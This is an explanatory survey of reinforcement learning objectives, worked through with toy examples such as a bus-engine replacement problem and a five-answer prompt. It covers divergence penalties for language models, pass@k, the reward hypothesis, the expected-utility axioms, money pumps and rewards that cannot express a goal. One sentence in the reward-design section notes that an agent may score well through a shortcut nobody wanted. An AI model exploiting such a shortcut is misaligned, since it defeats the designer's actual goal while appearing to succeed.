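# Reinforcement learning objectives other than expected cumulative reward, and what divergence terms change

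## Returns, policies and divergences

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to make decisions from numerical rewards. The agent acts, its surroundings change, and it receives a reward. A training procedure then adjusts the agent to make actions with good consequences more likely. Engineers use reinforcement learning to control robots and build game-playing programs, and AI companies use it to train language models.

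Rewards come at different times and depend partly on chance, so maximising reward requires a definition of "more reward". Behaviours are usually ranked by expected cumulative reward, which is the sum of the rewards in a run, averaged over everything random. A designer might also care about the spread of outcomes or how widely the agent explores. Designers training language models often subtract a penalty that grows as the model moves away from the one training began with. Whether the usual definition is better than these alternatives is disputed, and stating the question properly requires a few terms.

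### An engine with two states

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (Rawat, 2026) uses a simplified version of a problem that the economist John Rust published in 1987, small enough to solve by hand. Each period, a manager either keeps or replaces a bus engine whose mileage is low or high. Keeping a low-mileage engine earns 1, and half the time the engine has high mileage by the next period. Keeping a high-mileage engine earns 0.2, and its mileage stays high. Replacing the engine costs 0.5 and returns the mileage to low.

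The state is the mileage, which together with the action determines the probabilities of what happens next. The actions are keeping and replacing the engine. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. "Keep at low mileage, replace at high" and "toss a coin whenever the mileage is high" are both policies. The reward here is a Markov reward because it depends only on the current state and action. A bonus for never replacing two engines in a row would not be Markov, because it also depends on the previous period's action.

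The return is the sum of the rewards in one run, with later rewards counting for less. Rawat sets the discount factor at 0.9, so each period of delay multiplies a reward's weight by 0.9. If the manager follows the first policy and the mileage is low, low, high, low, the first four periods contribute 1 + 0.9 − 0.405 + 0.729 = 2.224. Murphy (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview, that discounting keeps the sum finite when the run never ends and favours reaching a goal sooner. One can also read a factor of 0.9 as a one-in-ten chance that the run ends each period.

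Another run of the same policy would give another return, since the engine ages at random. The expected return averages over that randomness, and maximising it is the standard objective. For "keep at low, replace at high" it solves two equations:

V(low) = 1 + 0.9 × [½ V(low) + ½ V(high)]

V(high) = −0.5 + 0.9 × V(low)

The solution is an expected return of 5.34 starting from low mileage and 4.31 from high. A manager who never replaces the engine gets 3.45 from low mileage. Rawat finds that the first policy is optimal, and that taking the other action once would reduce the expected return by 1.03 at low mileage and 0.23 at high. Exactly one policy is therefore optimal under the standard objective in this problem.

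The same numbers can also be computed from a policy's occupancy measure, which records how often the policy visits each pair of state and action, with later visits discounted and the weights scaled to add up to 1. If the business stopped with probability 0.1 each period, the occupancy of a pair would be the chance that it was the last pair visited. From a low-mileage start, the optimal policy has an occupancy of 0.690 for keeping a low-mileage engine and 0.310 for replacing a high-mileage one. Multiplying each occupancy by its reward, adding the results, and dividing by 0.1 to undo the scaling gives (0.690 × 1 − 0.310 × 0.5) / 0.1, which is 5.34 again, up to rounding.

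Milosevic and Scherf (2025), in *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning*, prove this identity for every policy, so expected return is linear in the occupancy measure, with the rewards as fixed weights. If the manager tosses a fair coin on the first day to choose between the optimal policy and never replacing, the resulting occupancy measure is the midpoint of the measures for those two policies. Its expected return is the midpoint of 5.34 and 3.45, about 4.40. Many alternatives to the standard objective lack this property. For instance, an objective that increases as visits are spread more evenly over the states can be higher at the midpoint than at either end.

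### Language models as policies

A language model fits the scheme almost exactly. In the set-up that Murphy describes for mathematics and reasoning problems, the prompt is the state, the whole response is the action, and the run ends after that one step. The return is therefore the reward for the response, with no discounting. The policy is the model's probability distribution over responses, which for a fixed prompt is also the occupancy measure.

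One can also model the same process one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The state is then the prompt plus the tokens written so far, the action is the next token, and the reward is zero until the last token. The expected return is the same, because the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

For mathematics and code, the reward is often verifiable, meaning that an automatic check compares the final answer with a known one or runs a set of tests, and gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Expected reward is then the probability of a correct response. Murphy adds that training on the reward alone can overfit to it, and that practitioners usually subtract a penalty for distance from a reference policy, typically the model as it was before reinforcement learning. The weight on this penalty, beta, is called the penalty strength. This description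 does not specify how to measure distance.

### Entropy, KL and chi-squared

Take a fair coin as the reference policy, and as the trained policy a coin that lands heads nine times in ten.

Entropy measures how spread out a single distribution is. It is the average of −log p over draws from the distribution, here with natural logarithms. The fair coin has entropy 0.693, the maximum for two outcomes, the biased coin has 0.325, and a coin with two heads has 0.

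A divergence compares two distributions. KL(p||q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(p/q) over draws from p, and the order matters. With the trained policy in the first place it is the reverse KL:

0.9 log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.5) = 0.368

With the trained policy in the second place it is the forward KL:

0.5 log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.1) = 0.511

The gap between the forward and reverse KL can be infinite. If the reference is a fair coin and the trained policy is a two-headed coin, the reverse KL is log 2, or about 0.693. The forward KL is infinite because it averages over what the reference does, and the reference produces tails half the time while the trained policy gives tails probability zero. The reverse KL is infinite in the opposite case, when the trained policy produces something that the reference never would.

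Reverse KL is the usual penalty for language models. It is convenient because it is an average over the trained policy's own responses, which training already samples. The logarithm also turns the product of token probabilities into a sum, so engineers can apply the penalty token by token.

The chi-squared divergence is the average, under the reference, of (p/q − 1) squared. For the two coins it is 0.5 × 0.8² + 0.5 × 0.8² = 0.64. It grows much faster than the reverse KL when the probability ratios are large. If the trained policy always gives a response that has a probability of one in a thousand under the reference, the reverse KL is log 1000, about 6.9, while the chi-squared divergence is 999.

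### Five answers, three of them correct

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives a toy example in which all of these quantities are easy to compute. One prompt has five possible answers, to which the reference policy assigns probabilities 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25. The first three answers are correct and earn a reward of 1; the last two earn 0. The reference policy is therefore correct half the time.

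Write q1 to q5 for the probabilities under some other policy. Its expected reward is q1 + q2 + q3, which is the same as 1 − (q4 + q5). This reaches its maximum of 1 exactly when q4 and q5 are both zero. How the policy divides its probability among the three correct answers does not enter the sum at all, so infinitely many policies tie for first place. Three of them stand below the reference in this table:

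| Policy | Probabilities | Expected reward | Entropy | KL from reference (reverse) | Chi-squared from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.57 | 0 | 0 |
| Filtered model | 0.20, 0.44, 0.36, 0, 0 | 1 | 1.05 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| Even split | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 0, 0 | 1 | 1.10 | 0.75 | 1.23 |
| First answer only | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 2.30 | 9.00 |

The filtered model is the reference policy conditioned on the answer being correct. It drops the wrong answers and rescales the probabilities of the correct ones, which keep their relative odds. Under the standard objective, it ties with a policy that always gives the same correct answer. The bus engine problem had no such ties, and as Dymetman points out, neither does any one-step problem with a single best response. Ties appear when several responses share the top reward, which is the normal case with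 a verifiable reward because most problems have many acceptable write-ups.

When policies tie on the objective, the starting point, the update rule and chance in the early samples determine which one training reaches. An extra term in the objective can also determine this, and different terms can favor different policies. Among the tied policies, both divergences are smallest at the filtered model, while entropy is largest at the even split.

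Pass@k, the finer measure of success that people usually use, does not separate the tied policies. It is the chance that at least one of k sampled responses is correct. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) uses the formula 1 − (1 − p)^k for a single prompt on which the policy succeeds with probability p. The reference policy has pass@1 of 0.5 and pass@4 of 0.94. The formula depends on the policy only through p, and every tied policy has p = 1, so each has pass@k of 1 for every k, whether it gives three answers or one.

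Pass@k adds information beyond pass@1 only when averaged over many prompts. Suppose a model succeeds on two prompts with probabilities 0.5 and 0.2, and training moves these to 1 and 0. Average pass@1 rises from 0.35 to 0.5, while average pass@8 falls from 0.91 to 0.5. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) attributes reported falls in pass@k to this movement of success rates towards 0 and 1. Evaluators estimate pass@k for a range of k by drawing n responses to each prompt, counting the correct ones, and computing the chance that k responses picked at random from the n include at least one correct response. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) does this with 256 responses per problem.

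Pass@k curves need careful interpretation. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, compared nine publicly available trained models with their base models, prompt by prompt. Only one showed a statistically certified gain at small k together with a loss at large k, and only narrowly. Limits on response length alone could create or hide this pattern.

### Three meanings of "justified"

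People who defend or attack an objective may be applying different tests. One test is whether the objective states the goal correctly. In most applications, a designer has the goal and a separate agent does the learning, so the objective can misstate what the designer wants. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes this case from that of an agent with its own goals. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) measures how closely a person's ranking of possible distributions over runs agrees with the ranking implied by a reward function and discount factor. Where the rankings disagree, an agent may score well by a shortcut that nobody wanted.

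A more abstract test of an objective is whether it follows from axioms of rational choice. Bowling and colleagues treat a goal as a set of preferences between probability distributions over histories, and ask what those preferences must satisfy before maximising expected cumulative reward can represent them. The claim that it can represent any goal is called the reward hypothesis. These axioms constrain the form of an objective but not its content, so a manager who forgot to count the cost of breakdowns could have consistent preferences and still pursue the wrong objective.

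The remaining test is whether training on the objective produces policies that are good by some other measure. An objective can misstate the goal and still pass this test. Suppose the bus company discounts at 0.9, but the engineer trains with 0.7. The training objective undervalues the future, but its optimal policy is still to keep at low mileage and replace at high mileage. At 0.5, the optimal policy becomes never to replace, which reduces the company's expected return from a low-mileage start by more than a third. Outside toy problems, training with the wrong discount factor can even produce better policies than training with the right one. *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) cites several results in which a lower factor improved final performance when data were scarce or the approximation was coarse, along with settings in which it made performance worse.

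The reverse failure is just as common. A verifiable reward can match the designer's goal exactly and still provide no learning signal if the problem is so hard that every sampled response scores 0.

These tests call for different evidence. Someone who favours a KL penalty because it keeps trained models varied is making a practical claim, which an experiment could refute. Someone who says the penalty belongs in the goal itself, because a sensible designer ought to care about distance from the reference policy, is making a claim about goals or rationality, which benchmark scores don't directly test. The five answers show how much this difference can matter. Expected reward states the goal exactly, and the ties are harmless, if the designer only wants a correct answer, but it omits part of the goal if the designer wants correct answers of several kinds.

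## The axioms that would justify maximising expected return

The reward hypothesis goes back to Richard Sutton, who wrote in 2004 that all our goals and purposes "can be well thought of as" maximising the expected cumulative sum of a single number, the reward. Nobody can prove or refute this claim as it stands, because it doesn't define "goals", "purposes" or "well thought of as". Bowling and colleagues defined each phrase and then worked out which goals the hypothesis covers.

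In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) define goals using histories, which are finite, ordered records of what the agent observed and did. The definition does not involve the environment, so the manager of the bus engine can prefer a history without high-mileage periods even if no policy can deliver one. A policy and an environment together generate a distribution over histories of each length. One policy is at least as good as another if, from some length onwards, its distribution is at least as good at every length. Abel and Ho call this link between outcomes and policies natural, but only one choice among several.

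Stated mathematically, the hypothesis is that for every goal, there is a reward and a discount for each step such that the expected discounted sum of rewards ranks policies exactly as the goal does. Bowling and colleagues let the discount differ from step to step so that one formula covers tasks that end, tasks that never end, and tasks without discounting.

### Four axioms and a scale

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern had solved a simpler problem in the 1940s, for gambles whose outcomes don't unfold over time. Take gambles over three snacks: an apple, a banana and a bar of chocolate. Write A ≽ B for "A is at least as good as B" and A ~ B for indifference, and let pA + (1−p)B be the gamble that gives A with probability p and B otherwise. The four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms are:

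- Completeness: for any A and B, A ≽ B or B ≽ A, or both. Someone who would be equally happy with the apple or the banana satisfies this. Someone who cannot compare them at all does not.
- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. Someone who likes apples at least as much as bananas, and bananas at least as much as chocolate, must like apples at least as much as chocolate.
- Independence: A ≽ B exactly when pA + (1−p)C ≽ pB + (1−p)C, for every p strictly between 0 and 1. Suppose two equally weighted coins both give chocolate on tails, while heads gives an apple with one and a banana with the other. Anyone who prefers apples to bananas must prefer to toss the apple coin.
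- Continuity: if A ≽ B ≽ C, then pA + (1−p)C ~ B for some p. Some weighting of a coin between apple and chocolate must be exactly as good as a banana for certain.

These conditions are enough to build a utility scale. Suppose a person strictly prefers an apple to a banana and a banana to chocolate. We assign the apple a utility of 1 and the chocolate 0. By continuity, some chance of an apple, with chocolate otherwise, is exactly as good to the person as a banana. That chance, say 0.6, is the banana's utility. Now suppose a gamble gives a banana or chocolate with equal chances. Independence lets us replace the banana with a 0.6 chance of an apple, so the whole gamble is as good as a 0.3 chance of an apple. Every gamble over the three snacks can be reduced in this way to a chance of an apple, which equals the gamble's expected utility. Independence also makes a larger chance of an apple better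 than a smaller one, so the person prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) gives a machine-checked proof of the theorem that constructs the utility function from mixtures in the same way.

The choice of 1 and 0 was arbitrary. Adding a constant to every value, or multiplying every value by a positive constant, gives a scale that represents the same preferences, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit represent the same temperatures. Abel and Ho conclude that a reward of 7 has meaning only through the preferences it represents.

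### From utility to reward

If preferences over histories satisfy the four axioms, each history h has a utility u(h). The reward for each step can then be defined as the change in utility that the step brings, u(history after the step) minus u(history before it). These rewards add up to the utility of the whole history, so maximising expected return is the same as maximising expected utility. The four axioms are therefore enough to establish a version of the reward hypothesis.

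Such a reward can depend on everything that has happened, whereas most reinforcement learning algorithms assume a Markov reward, which depends only on the current state and action. For example, suppose a museum is worth 4 to a tourist and a park 3, and a second visit to either adds nothing. The reward for entering the museum is 4 the first time and 0 the second, so computing it requires a record of where the tourist has already been.

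Bowling and colleagues close the gap with an axiom called temporal γ-indifference. They begin by observing that preferences between gambles can express how large a difference is. To prefer A to B by the same margin as C to D is to be indifferent between an even chance of A or D and an even chance of B or C. With uneven chances one can express any ratio of margins. The axiom uses this to require that putting a step t in front of two futures multiplies the gap between them by a factor γ(t), between 0 and 1, whatever the futures are. Writing t·A for "t, then A", it reads:

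[1/(1+γ(t))] (t·A) + [γ(t)/(1+γ(t))] B ~ [1/(1+γ(t))] (t·B) + [γ(t)/(1+γ(t))] A

Suppose t is half an hour in a queue, A is a concert and B is an evening in the library. If γ(t) is 1, the person has an even chance of each evening and must queue before one of them. The axiom requires them to be indifferent about which one, however much better the concert would be. If γ(t) is 0.9, queueing first reduces the difference in utility between the evenings by a tenth, so the weights shift to 0.526 for the evening with the queue and 0.474 for the one without. With utilities of 10 for the concert, 2 for the library and −1 for the queue, both sides have an expected utility of 5.16.

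The derivation takes three lines. Let A be any history h and B the empty history, and set the utility of the empty history to zero, which the free choice of scale allows. Define r(t) as the utility of the one-step history t. Taking expected utilities on both sides of the axiom gives

[u(t·h) + γ(t) × 0] / (1+γ(t)) = [r(t) + γ(t) u(h)] / (1+γ(t))

and multiplying through by 1+γ(t) leaves

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h).

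Applying this repeatedly to a three-step history gives r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃). With γ fixed at 0.9, this is the bus manager's return. The reward now depends only on the current step. Conversely, any reward and discount of this form generate preferences that satisfy all five axioms. The tourist's preferences cannot be represented this way. Two museum visits in a row are worth 4, so 4 + γ × 4 = 4, and the museum's γ must be 0. But a museum visit followed by a park visit is worth 7, which requires the museum's γ to be 1.

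Bowling and colleagues built on two earlier papers. They credit Silviu Pitis with first comparing the usual objectives of reinforcement learning with the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, in 2019. Pitis argued that a fixed discount factor cannot capture every preference that we might consider rational, and added three axioms under which the discount varies with state and action. In 2022 Mehran Shakerinava and Siamak Ravanbakhsh used a condition called memorylessness, under which A ≽ B exactly when t·A ≽ t·B, so a shared past never changes the ranking of two futures. Memorylessness is easier to judge by intuition than temporal γ-indifference, and Bowling and colleagues prove that the two are equivalent, given the other four axioms, if γ may be any non-negative number. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) adapts the axiom to a single discount for all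 steps, the case most engineers use.

When a language model receives one reward for a whole response, there are no later steps to discount, so the case for maximising expected reward depends only on the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.

### What the theorem leaves open

The result is that a goal has a Markov reward if and only if it satisfies the five axioms. It does not show that rational people must have preferences that satisfy them, which would need a separate argument. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) warns that a designer who writes down a Markov reward imposes these axioms on the goal and should ask whether they fit it.

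The theorem also doesn't supply the reward. Bowling and colleagues give an algorithm that recovers the rewards and discounts from a preference relation. It sorts all the possible steps from worst to best, then searches for the gamble between the worst and best steps that is equally preferred to each one. But someone has to answer questions about gambles over every step the agent might take, so the algorithm doesn't help a designer who can't yet say whether a blunt answer is better than a tactful one.

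*On The Independence Axiom*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, distinguishes how much a person values an outcome from the utility in the theorem. People's choices between gambles define that utility, so it includes their attitude to risk. For example, someone whose utility is the square root of the money received prefers a certain €100, with a utility of 10, to an even chance of €220 or nothing, with an expected utility of 7.4. Such caution about money is compatible with all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. It is therefore a mistake to defend expected utility by saying that it just averages how good the outcomes are, or to attack it by pointing out that people dislike risk.

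Psychologists have documented many ways people's choices violate the axioms. Bowling and colleagues reply that a goal is distinct from the behaviour of someone pursuing it. That is a fair answer if the violations are errors, so we need to ask whether people would stand by any of these choices after thinking them over.

### Cycles, gaps and money pumps

The usual argument that a preference is irrational is a money pump, a series of trades in which someone with that preference knowingly pays for something they could have kept for free. Johan Gustafsson's book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) opens with an example of intransitive preferences. An academic in 1955 holds a contract for a full professorship at $5,000. They prefer it to an associate professorship at $5,500, and prefer the associate professorship to an assistant professorship at $6,000, but they prefer the assistant professorship to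 the full professorship because of the salary. The dean charges $20 for each exchange, and after three exchanges the academic has the original contract and $60 less.

An academic who foresaw the whole sequence would stop partway, so Gustafsson gives a version that works even on someone with foresight. The dean first offers to let the academic keep the full professorship for $20, with no further offers. If the academic refuses, the dean will offer the associate post, and if they refuse that too, the assistant post. Reasoning backwards, the academic sees that they would accept the assistant post at the last offer, and so would take the associate post at the middle offer to avoid it. Refusing to pay therefore leads to the associate post, which they like less than the full professorship minus $20. So they pay, although they could have kept the full professorship for free by turning down all three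 offers. This argument is a good part of why transitivity has few serious opponents.

Completeness is more contested. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan draw on the philosopher Ruth Chang's discussion of values such as happiness and justice, which may have no common measure. Someone choosing between careers in medicine and music may have no preference between them. If they were indifferent, an extra €100 a year in the medical job would lead them to choose medicine, but often it doesn't. Robert Aumann argued in 1962 that people can't be expected to satisfy the axiom, and developed a utility theory without it.

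Gustafsson holds that there is a compelling money-pump argument for completeness as well. In the familiar version, applied to the career example, the person starts with the medical job and the extra €100, accepts a swap to music because they don't prefer medicine, and then accepts a swap to the medical job without the €100. They end up with something plainly worse than what they started with, though their preferences didn't compel either swap. A person can avoid the pump by refusing anything worse than an option they have already given up. But their choices then depend on what they turned down earlier, which defenders of the axioms regard as a fault in itself.

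*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) formally drops the completeness axiom, modelling a person with several competing utilities and replacing the single payoff with a vector. It also criticises how developers collect preference data for aligning AI systems, because people comparing two responses generally have to choose one and cannot record that the two are incomparable. A reward fitted to such data ranks every pair of responses, even pairs that people could not rank. Developers have to release some policy in the end, so they may have to fill in some rankings arbitrarily, but training then optimises for those rankings as strongly as for considered ones.

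### The Allais choices

Most of the argument has been about independence. The French economist Maurice Allais published the classic case against it in 1953. Imagine a lottery with 100 numbered tickets, of which you will draw one. In the first situation you choose between A and B, and in the second between C and D:

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | €1 million | €1 million | €1 million |
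| B | nothing | €5 million | €1 million |
| C | €1 million | €1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | €5 million | nothing |

Most people choose A, which is certain, over B. Most also choose D over C, since they will probably win nothing either way and D has the far larger prize. No utility function allows both choices. Set the utility of nothing to 0 and of €5 million to 1, and let x be the utility of €1 million. Preferring A to B requires x > 0.89x + 0.10, so x must be above 0.909. Preferring D to C requires 0.10 > 0.11x, so x must be below 0.909. The choices breach independence because the options within each pair in the table differ only on tickets 1 to 11, and differ in the same way in both pairs. Under independence, the prize they share on the other 89 tickets should not affect the choice.

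*On The Independence Axiom* argues that the choices are reasonable. The 89 tickets pay a million in the first situation and nothing in the second, so only the first situation offers a guaranteed million. A person considering the whole gamble may care about losing that guarantee.

One reply is to accept the choices and keep the axiom by describing the outcomes more fully. Drawing ticket 1 under B means getting nothing after passing up a certain million, which may be worse than simply getting nothing. If that outcome has a utility of −1 and the million 0.85, then A has an expected utility of 0.85 against 0.8465 for B, and D has 0.10 against 0.0935 for C, which matches what most people choose. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) generalises this by showing that once an outcome includes what would have happened under the other options, preferences based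 on expected utility satisfy all four axioms again. Gustafsson warns that with no limit on redescription the axioms would exclude nothing, because any inconsistency disappears if the outcomes are divided finely enough, and so proposes distinguishing two outcomes only where it is rational to care about the difference. Redescription also has a practical drawback in reinforcement learning, because the reward would have to depend on options that the agent never took.

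The other reply is that Allais preferences can leave you worse off, whichever ticket is drawn, when a choice unfolds in stages. The philosophers Bradley and Stefansson trace this debate back to the 1980s. Suppose the organiser first announces whether the ticket is above 11, and only then its number. You hold C and pay €1 to exchange it for D. If the ticket is above 11, you win nothing, as you would have with C. If it is 11 or below, D now gives you ten chances in eleven of €5 million, while C would give you €1 million for certain. If you prefer the certain million, you pay another €1 to return to C. Either way, you get what C would have paid, less one or two euros. If you prefer the gamble, you lose in the same way on the other pair, paying to move from B to A and then back.

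Peter Hammond gave the argument a general form in 1988. As the LessWrong essay presents it, independence follows from dynamic consistency and consequentialism together. Dynamic consistency means carrying out the plan you made, and consequentialism here means considering, at each point, only what can still happen. Someone who rejects independence must therefore give up one of these conditions or have preferences over plans that they can't act on.

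A person with foresight knows they would switch back from D to C, so they don't pay to get D. The essay counts this as immunity from money pumps, which seems too generous. Suppose this person already holds D, can exchange it for C for free after the announcement, and can pay €1 now to give up that option. They foresee that they would otherwise switch to C, so they pay, even though they could keep D for free by not switching. The dean's opening offer has the same structure.

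In a 1990 book, Edward McClennen answered with resolute choice, which means picking the best overall plan and carrying it out, even when you would choose differently if starting afresh. A resolute person takes D, hears that the ticket is 11 or below, and keeps D, so no one can extract any money from them. This violates consequentialism, because their reason for keeping D lies in 89 tickets that they did not draw. Gustafsson rejects resolute choice. Bowling and colleagues propose a condition they find much harder to deny than independence, under which the better way to continue a history stays the same whether that history is certain or only possible. But this is independence for gambles whose first stage the agent observes, so a resolute defender of the Allais choices will deny it as well. The dispute is over whether things that might have happened, but didn't, can be a reason for acting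 now, and money pumps can't settle it because they don't work on resolute choosers.

Resoluteness is easier for a machine than for a person, since training can fix a whole policy in advance. But planning is harder without some form of independence. In *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies*, Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup (2023) call a policy optimal if it is at least as good as any other from every history that can arise. They construct complete and transitive preferences for which no such policy exists, because the best plan at the outset is no longer best one step later. They also prove that a condition weaker than full independence is enough: mixing two options with a third must never reverse their order, though it may turn a strict preference into a tie. Under this condition there is always an optimal deterministic policy, which one can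 find by working backwards from the end. The Allais choices violate even this weaker condition, because the shared prize reverses the order of the options.

Recent theories restrict independence instead of abandoning it. *A Theory of Reference-Dependent Utility* (2026) applies it only where mixing does not change the point from which a person measures gains and losses. The LessWrong essay favours ergodicity economics, a theory in which an agent maximises the long-run growth rate of its wealth, but this is weaker evidence against the axiom than the essay suggests. When each bet multiplies wealth, maximising growth is equivalent to maximising expected log wealth and therefore satisfies independence. Independence is still the axiom to check in reinforcement learning, because many alternatives to the standard objective violate it, including most risk measures, constraints on a second reward,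 and KL penalties.

### Absolute priorities

Continuity seems harmless when the outcomes are snacks, but it is harder to accept when they are winning €10, winning nothing, and dying. It then implies that you would accept some small enough chance of death for the chance of €10. Many people say they would accept no such chance. The standard reply is that they accept one whenever they drive across town to save €10. This reply works well against individuals, but it doesn't show that a designer who puts safety strictly first is confused. Gustafsson also finds only something close to a money pump for this axiom.

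Melvin Hausner showed in the 1950s that without the continuity axiom, expected utility still holds, but utility becomes a list of numbers in which later entries matter only when all earlier ones tie. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) extends this to sequences of events and adds an axiom under which any chance of an unsafe outcome, however small, is worse than every gamble over safe ones. Two numbers are then enough, the probability of staying safe and, to break ties, the expected utility given safety. In the paper's example, an agent goes after a high reward where both routes are equally risky, but gives it up where the other route is safer. As in the usual theory, a finite problem with discounts below 1 always has a non-random policy that is optimal from every starting state.

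Putting safety strictly first means that return hardly ever affects the choice of policy, because real risks are almost never exactly equal. A policy with a 1.000% chance of disaster beats one with a 1.001% chance, however much more useful the riskier policy is. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that objectives which allow no trade-off at all may be uncommon in practice, and note that an ordinary reward may be enough when the environment is known and fixed. For example, if the smallest gap in risk between two policies is 0.001 and their returns differ by at most 100, any penalty above 100,000 for disaster puts safety first. But no single penalty can guarantee that priority in every environment, because the gaps may be smaller in some.

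### Order, repetition and timing

Temporal γ-indifference fails for ordinary, sensible goals, such as the tourist's goal of seeing new places or the goal of getting dressed. In getting dressed, a sock followed by a shoe is worth 1, but either alone is worth 0. The formula gives r(sock) + γ × u(shoe) = 0 + γ × 0 = 0 for every discount, instead of 1.

The standard reply is to accept that these preferences are rational and add the missing fact to the state. If the agent observes whether the sock is on, then "put on the shoe over a sock" and "put on the shoe over a bare foot" are different steps and can earn 1 and 0. The same method works for the bus company's bonus for never replacing two engines in a row, which needs one extra bit to record whether the previous action was a replacement. So this axiom is mostly a condition on how much the state records, and an engineer can often meet it by adding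 information to the state.

Preferences about timing are more problematic. Bowling and colleagues mention a person who prefers $110 in 101 days to $100 in 100 days, but takes the $100 when the hundredth day comes. If this person feels the same about a day's delay whenever it begins, they violate memorylessness, because adding a hundred days of waiting to both options reverses their preference. They can also lose money, by paying $1 now to switch to the later sum and another $1 on the hundredth day to switch back.

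Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, determines how much the state must record in tasks of fixed length when preferences may depend on past consumption, wealth or habits. Haskell keeps completeness, transitivity, continuity and a form of dynamic consistency, but allows more general ways of combining present with future, and of weighing risk, than a discounted expectation. Two histories can share one memory state if they end in the same physical state, are equally good under every common plan, and remain equivalent after any common next step. This grouping gives the smallest memory that still lets one evaluate plans step by step.

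That memory is a single bit for the sock and, for the tourist, the set of places already visited, which can take more than a million values with twenty attractions. Recording every visited place in the state makes the reward Markov again, but the agent then has to learn what to do in far more states and visits each one less often.

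## Goals that a reward function cannot express

The axioms determine when a Markov reward exists, but they are hard to check against a goal stated in everyday terms. A more direct test is to take a particular task and look for a reward that makes exactly the wanted policies optimal.

A designer can always make a chosen deterministic policy optimal by giving a reward of 1 when the agent does what that policy would do and 0 otherwise. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, point out that expressing a goal is therefore trivial if it only means making such a policy optimal. They also require the reward to rank imperfect policies correctly, because training rarely finds the optimum in a complex environment.

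In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) prove that there are goals no Markov reward can express. They show this for each of three kinds of goal: those that rank policies, those that rank individual runs, and those that only divide policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones. A reward expresses a goal of the last kind if all the acceptable policies tie for the highest expected return from the starting state and every other deterministic policy gets less.

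### Soup at one meal, salad at the other

One counterexample has two states and two actions, and the only acceptable policies are those that choose a different action in each state. For example, a cook might serve either soup or salad at lunch and at dinner, and want a fixed daily menu in which the two meals differ. The meal is the state and the dish is the action, so there are four deterministic policies, one for each menu.

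Write L for the reward at lunch and D for the reward at dinner. Adding up one day's return for the two acceptable menus gives

[L(soup) + γD(salad)] + [L(salad) + γD(soup)] = [L(soup) + γD(soup)] + [L(salad) + γD(salad)]

The right-hand side is the total for the two menus that repeat a dish. Since the totals are equal, the two varied menus cannot both score higher than the two repetitive ones. If the varied menus tie for the highest score, all four menus have that score.

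Bowling and colleagues trace this failure to the axiom of temporal γ-indifference, under which the utility of a day is the reward for lunch plus a non-negative multiple of the utility of dinner. Preferring salad for dinner after a lunch of soup requires salad to have a higher utility than soup, while preferring soup after a lunch of salad requires the opposite.

Abel and colleagues give "always move in the same direction" as another example, for a robot on a grid where the state is the robot's position. If the robot can end up on any square by chance, a reward function that allows all four directions must make each one optimal on every square, which makes any zigzag optimal too.

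A computer can check quickly whether any reward function expresses a given task. A policy's expected return is the sum of the rewards weighted by its occupancy measure, so requiring one policy to do better than another places a linear inequality on the unknown rewards. Abel and colleagues' algorithm computes occupancy measures for the acceptable policies and for every policy that differs from one of them in a single action. It then solves a linear program for rewards that give the acceptable policies equal returns and put the others below them by the widest possible margin. If that margin is zero, no reward function expresses the task.

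The researchers applied this test to randomly chosen sets of acceptable policies, 200 for each setting, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, no reward function could express some of the sets, and the share that could be expressed fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. The failures are therefore not limited to a few contrived cases, but random sets are a poor guide to how often real goals can't be expressed, because real goals usually have more structure.

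### A choice that never arises

The other counterexample in Abel and colleagues has a single acceptable policy, and the bus engine can illustrate it. If a manager starts at low mileage and replaces the engine every period, the engine never reaches high mileage. The policies "replace at low, keep at high" and "replace at low, replace at high" therefore produce the same runs and have the same expected return under every reward function, so no reward function can express the goal that only the first policy is acceptable.

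This goal violates none of the five axioms. Bowling and colleagues find that it instead violates their assumption that a goal ranks policies only by the distributions over histories they produce. The policies here produce identical distributions, so the assumption requires them to be equally good.

That answer is convincing if high mileage is impossible. But a designer who cares what a policy would do at high mileage probably suspects that it could happen, perhaps because a second-hand engine might arrive. The designer can then start a few runs at high mileage and give a reward of 1 for replacing the engine at low mileage or keeping it at high mileage, and 0 otherwise. Together, these make the wanted policy the only optimal one.

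### A limit on average fuel use

In a constrained decision problem, the agent maximises one expected return while keeping another above a limit. Suppose a driver makes two trips a day. A fast trip saves an hour but uses a litre more than the fuel allowance, while a slow trip saves no time and uses a litre less. The driver's goal is to maximise the average time saved while keeping average fuel use within the allowance.

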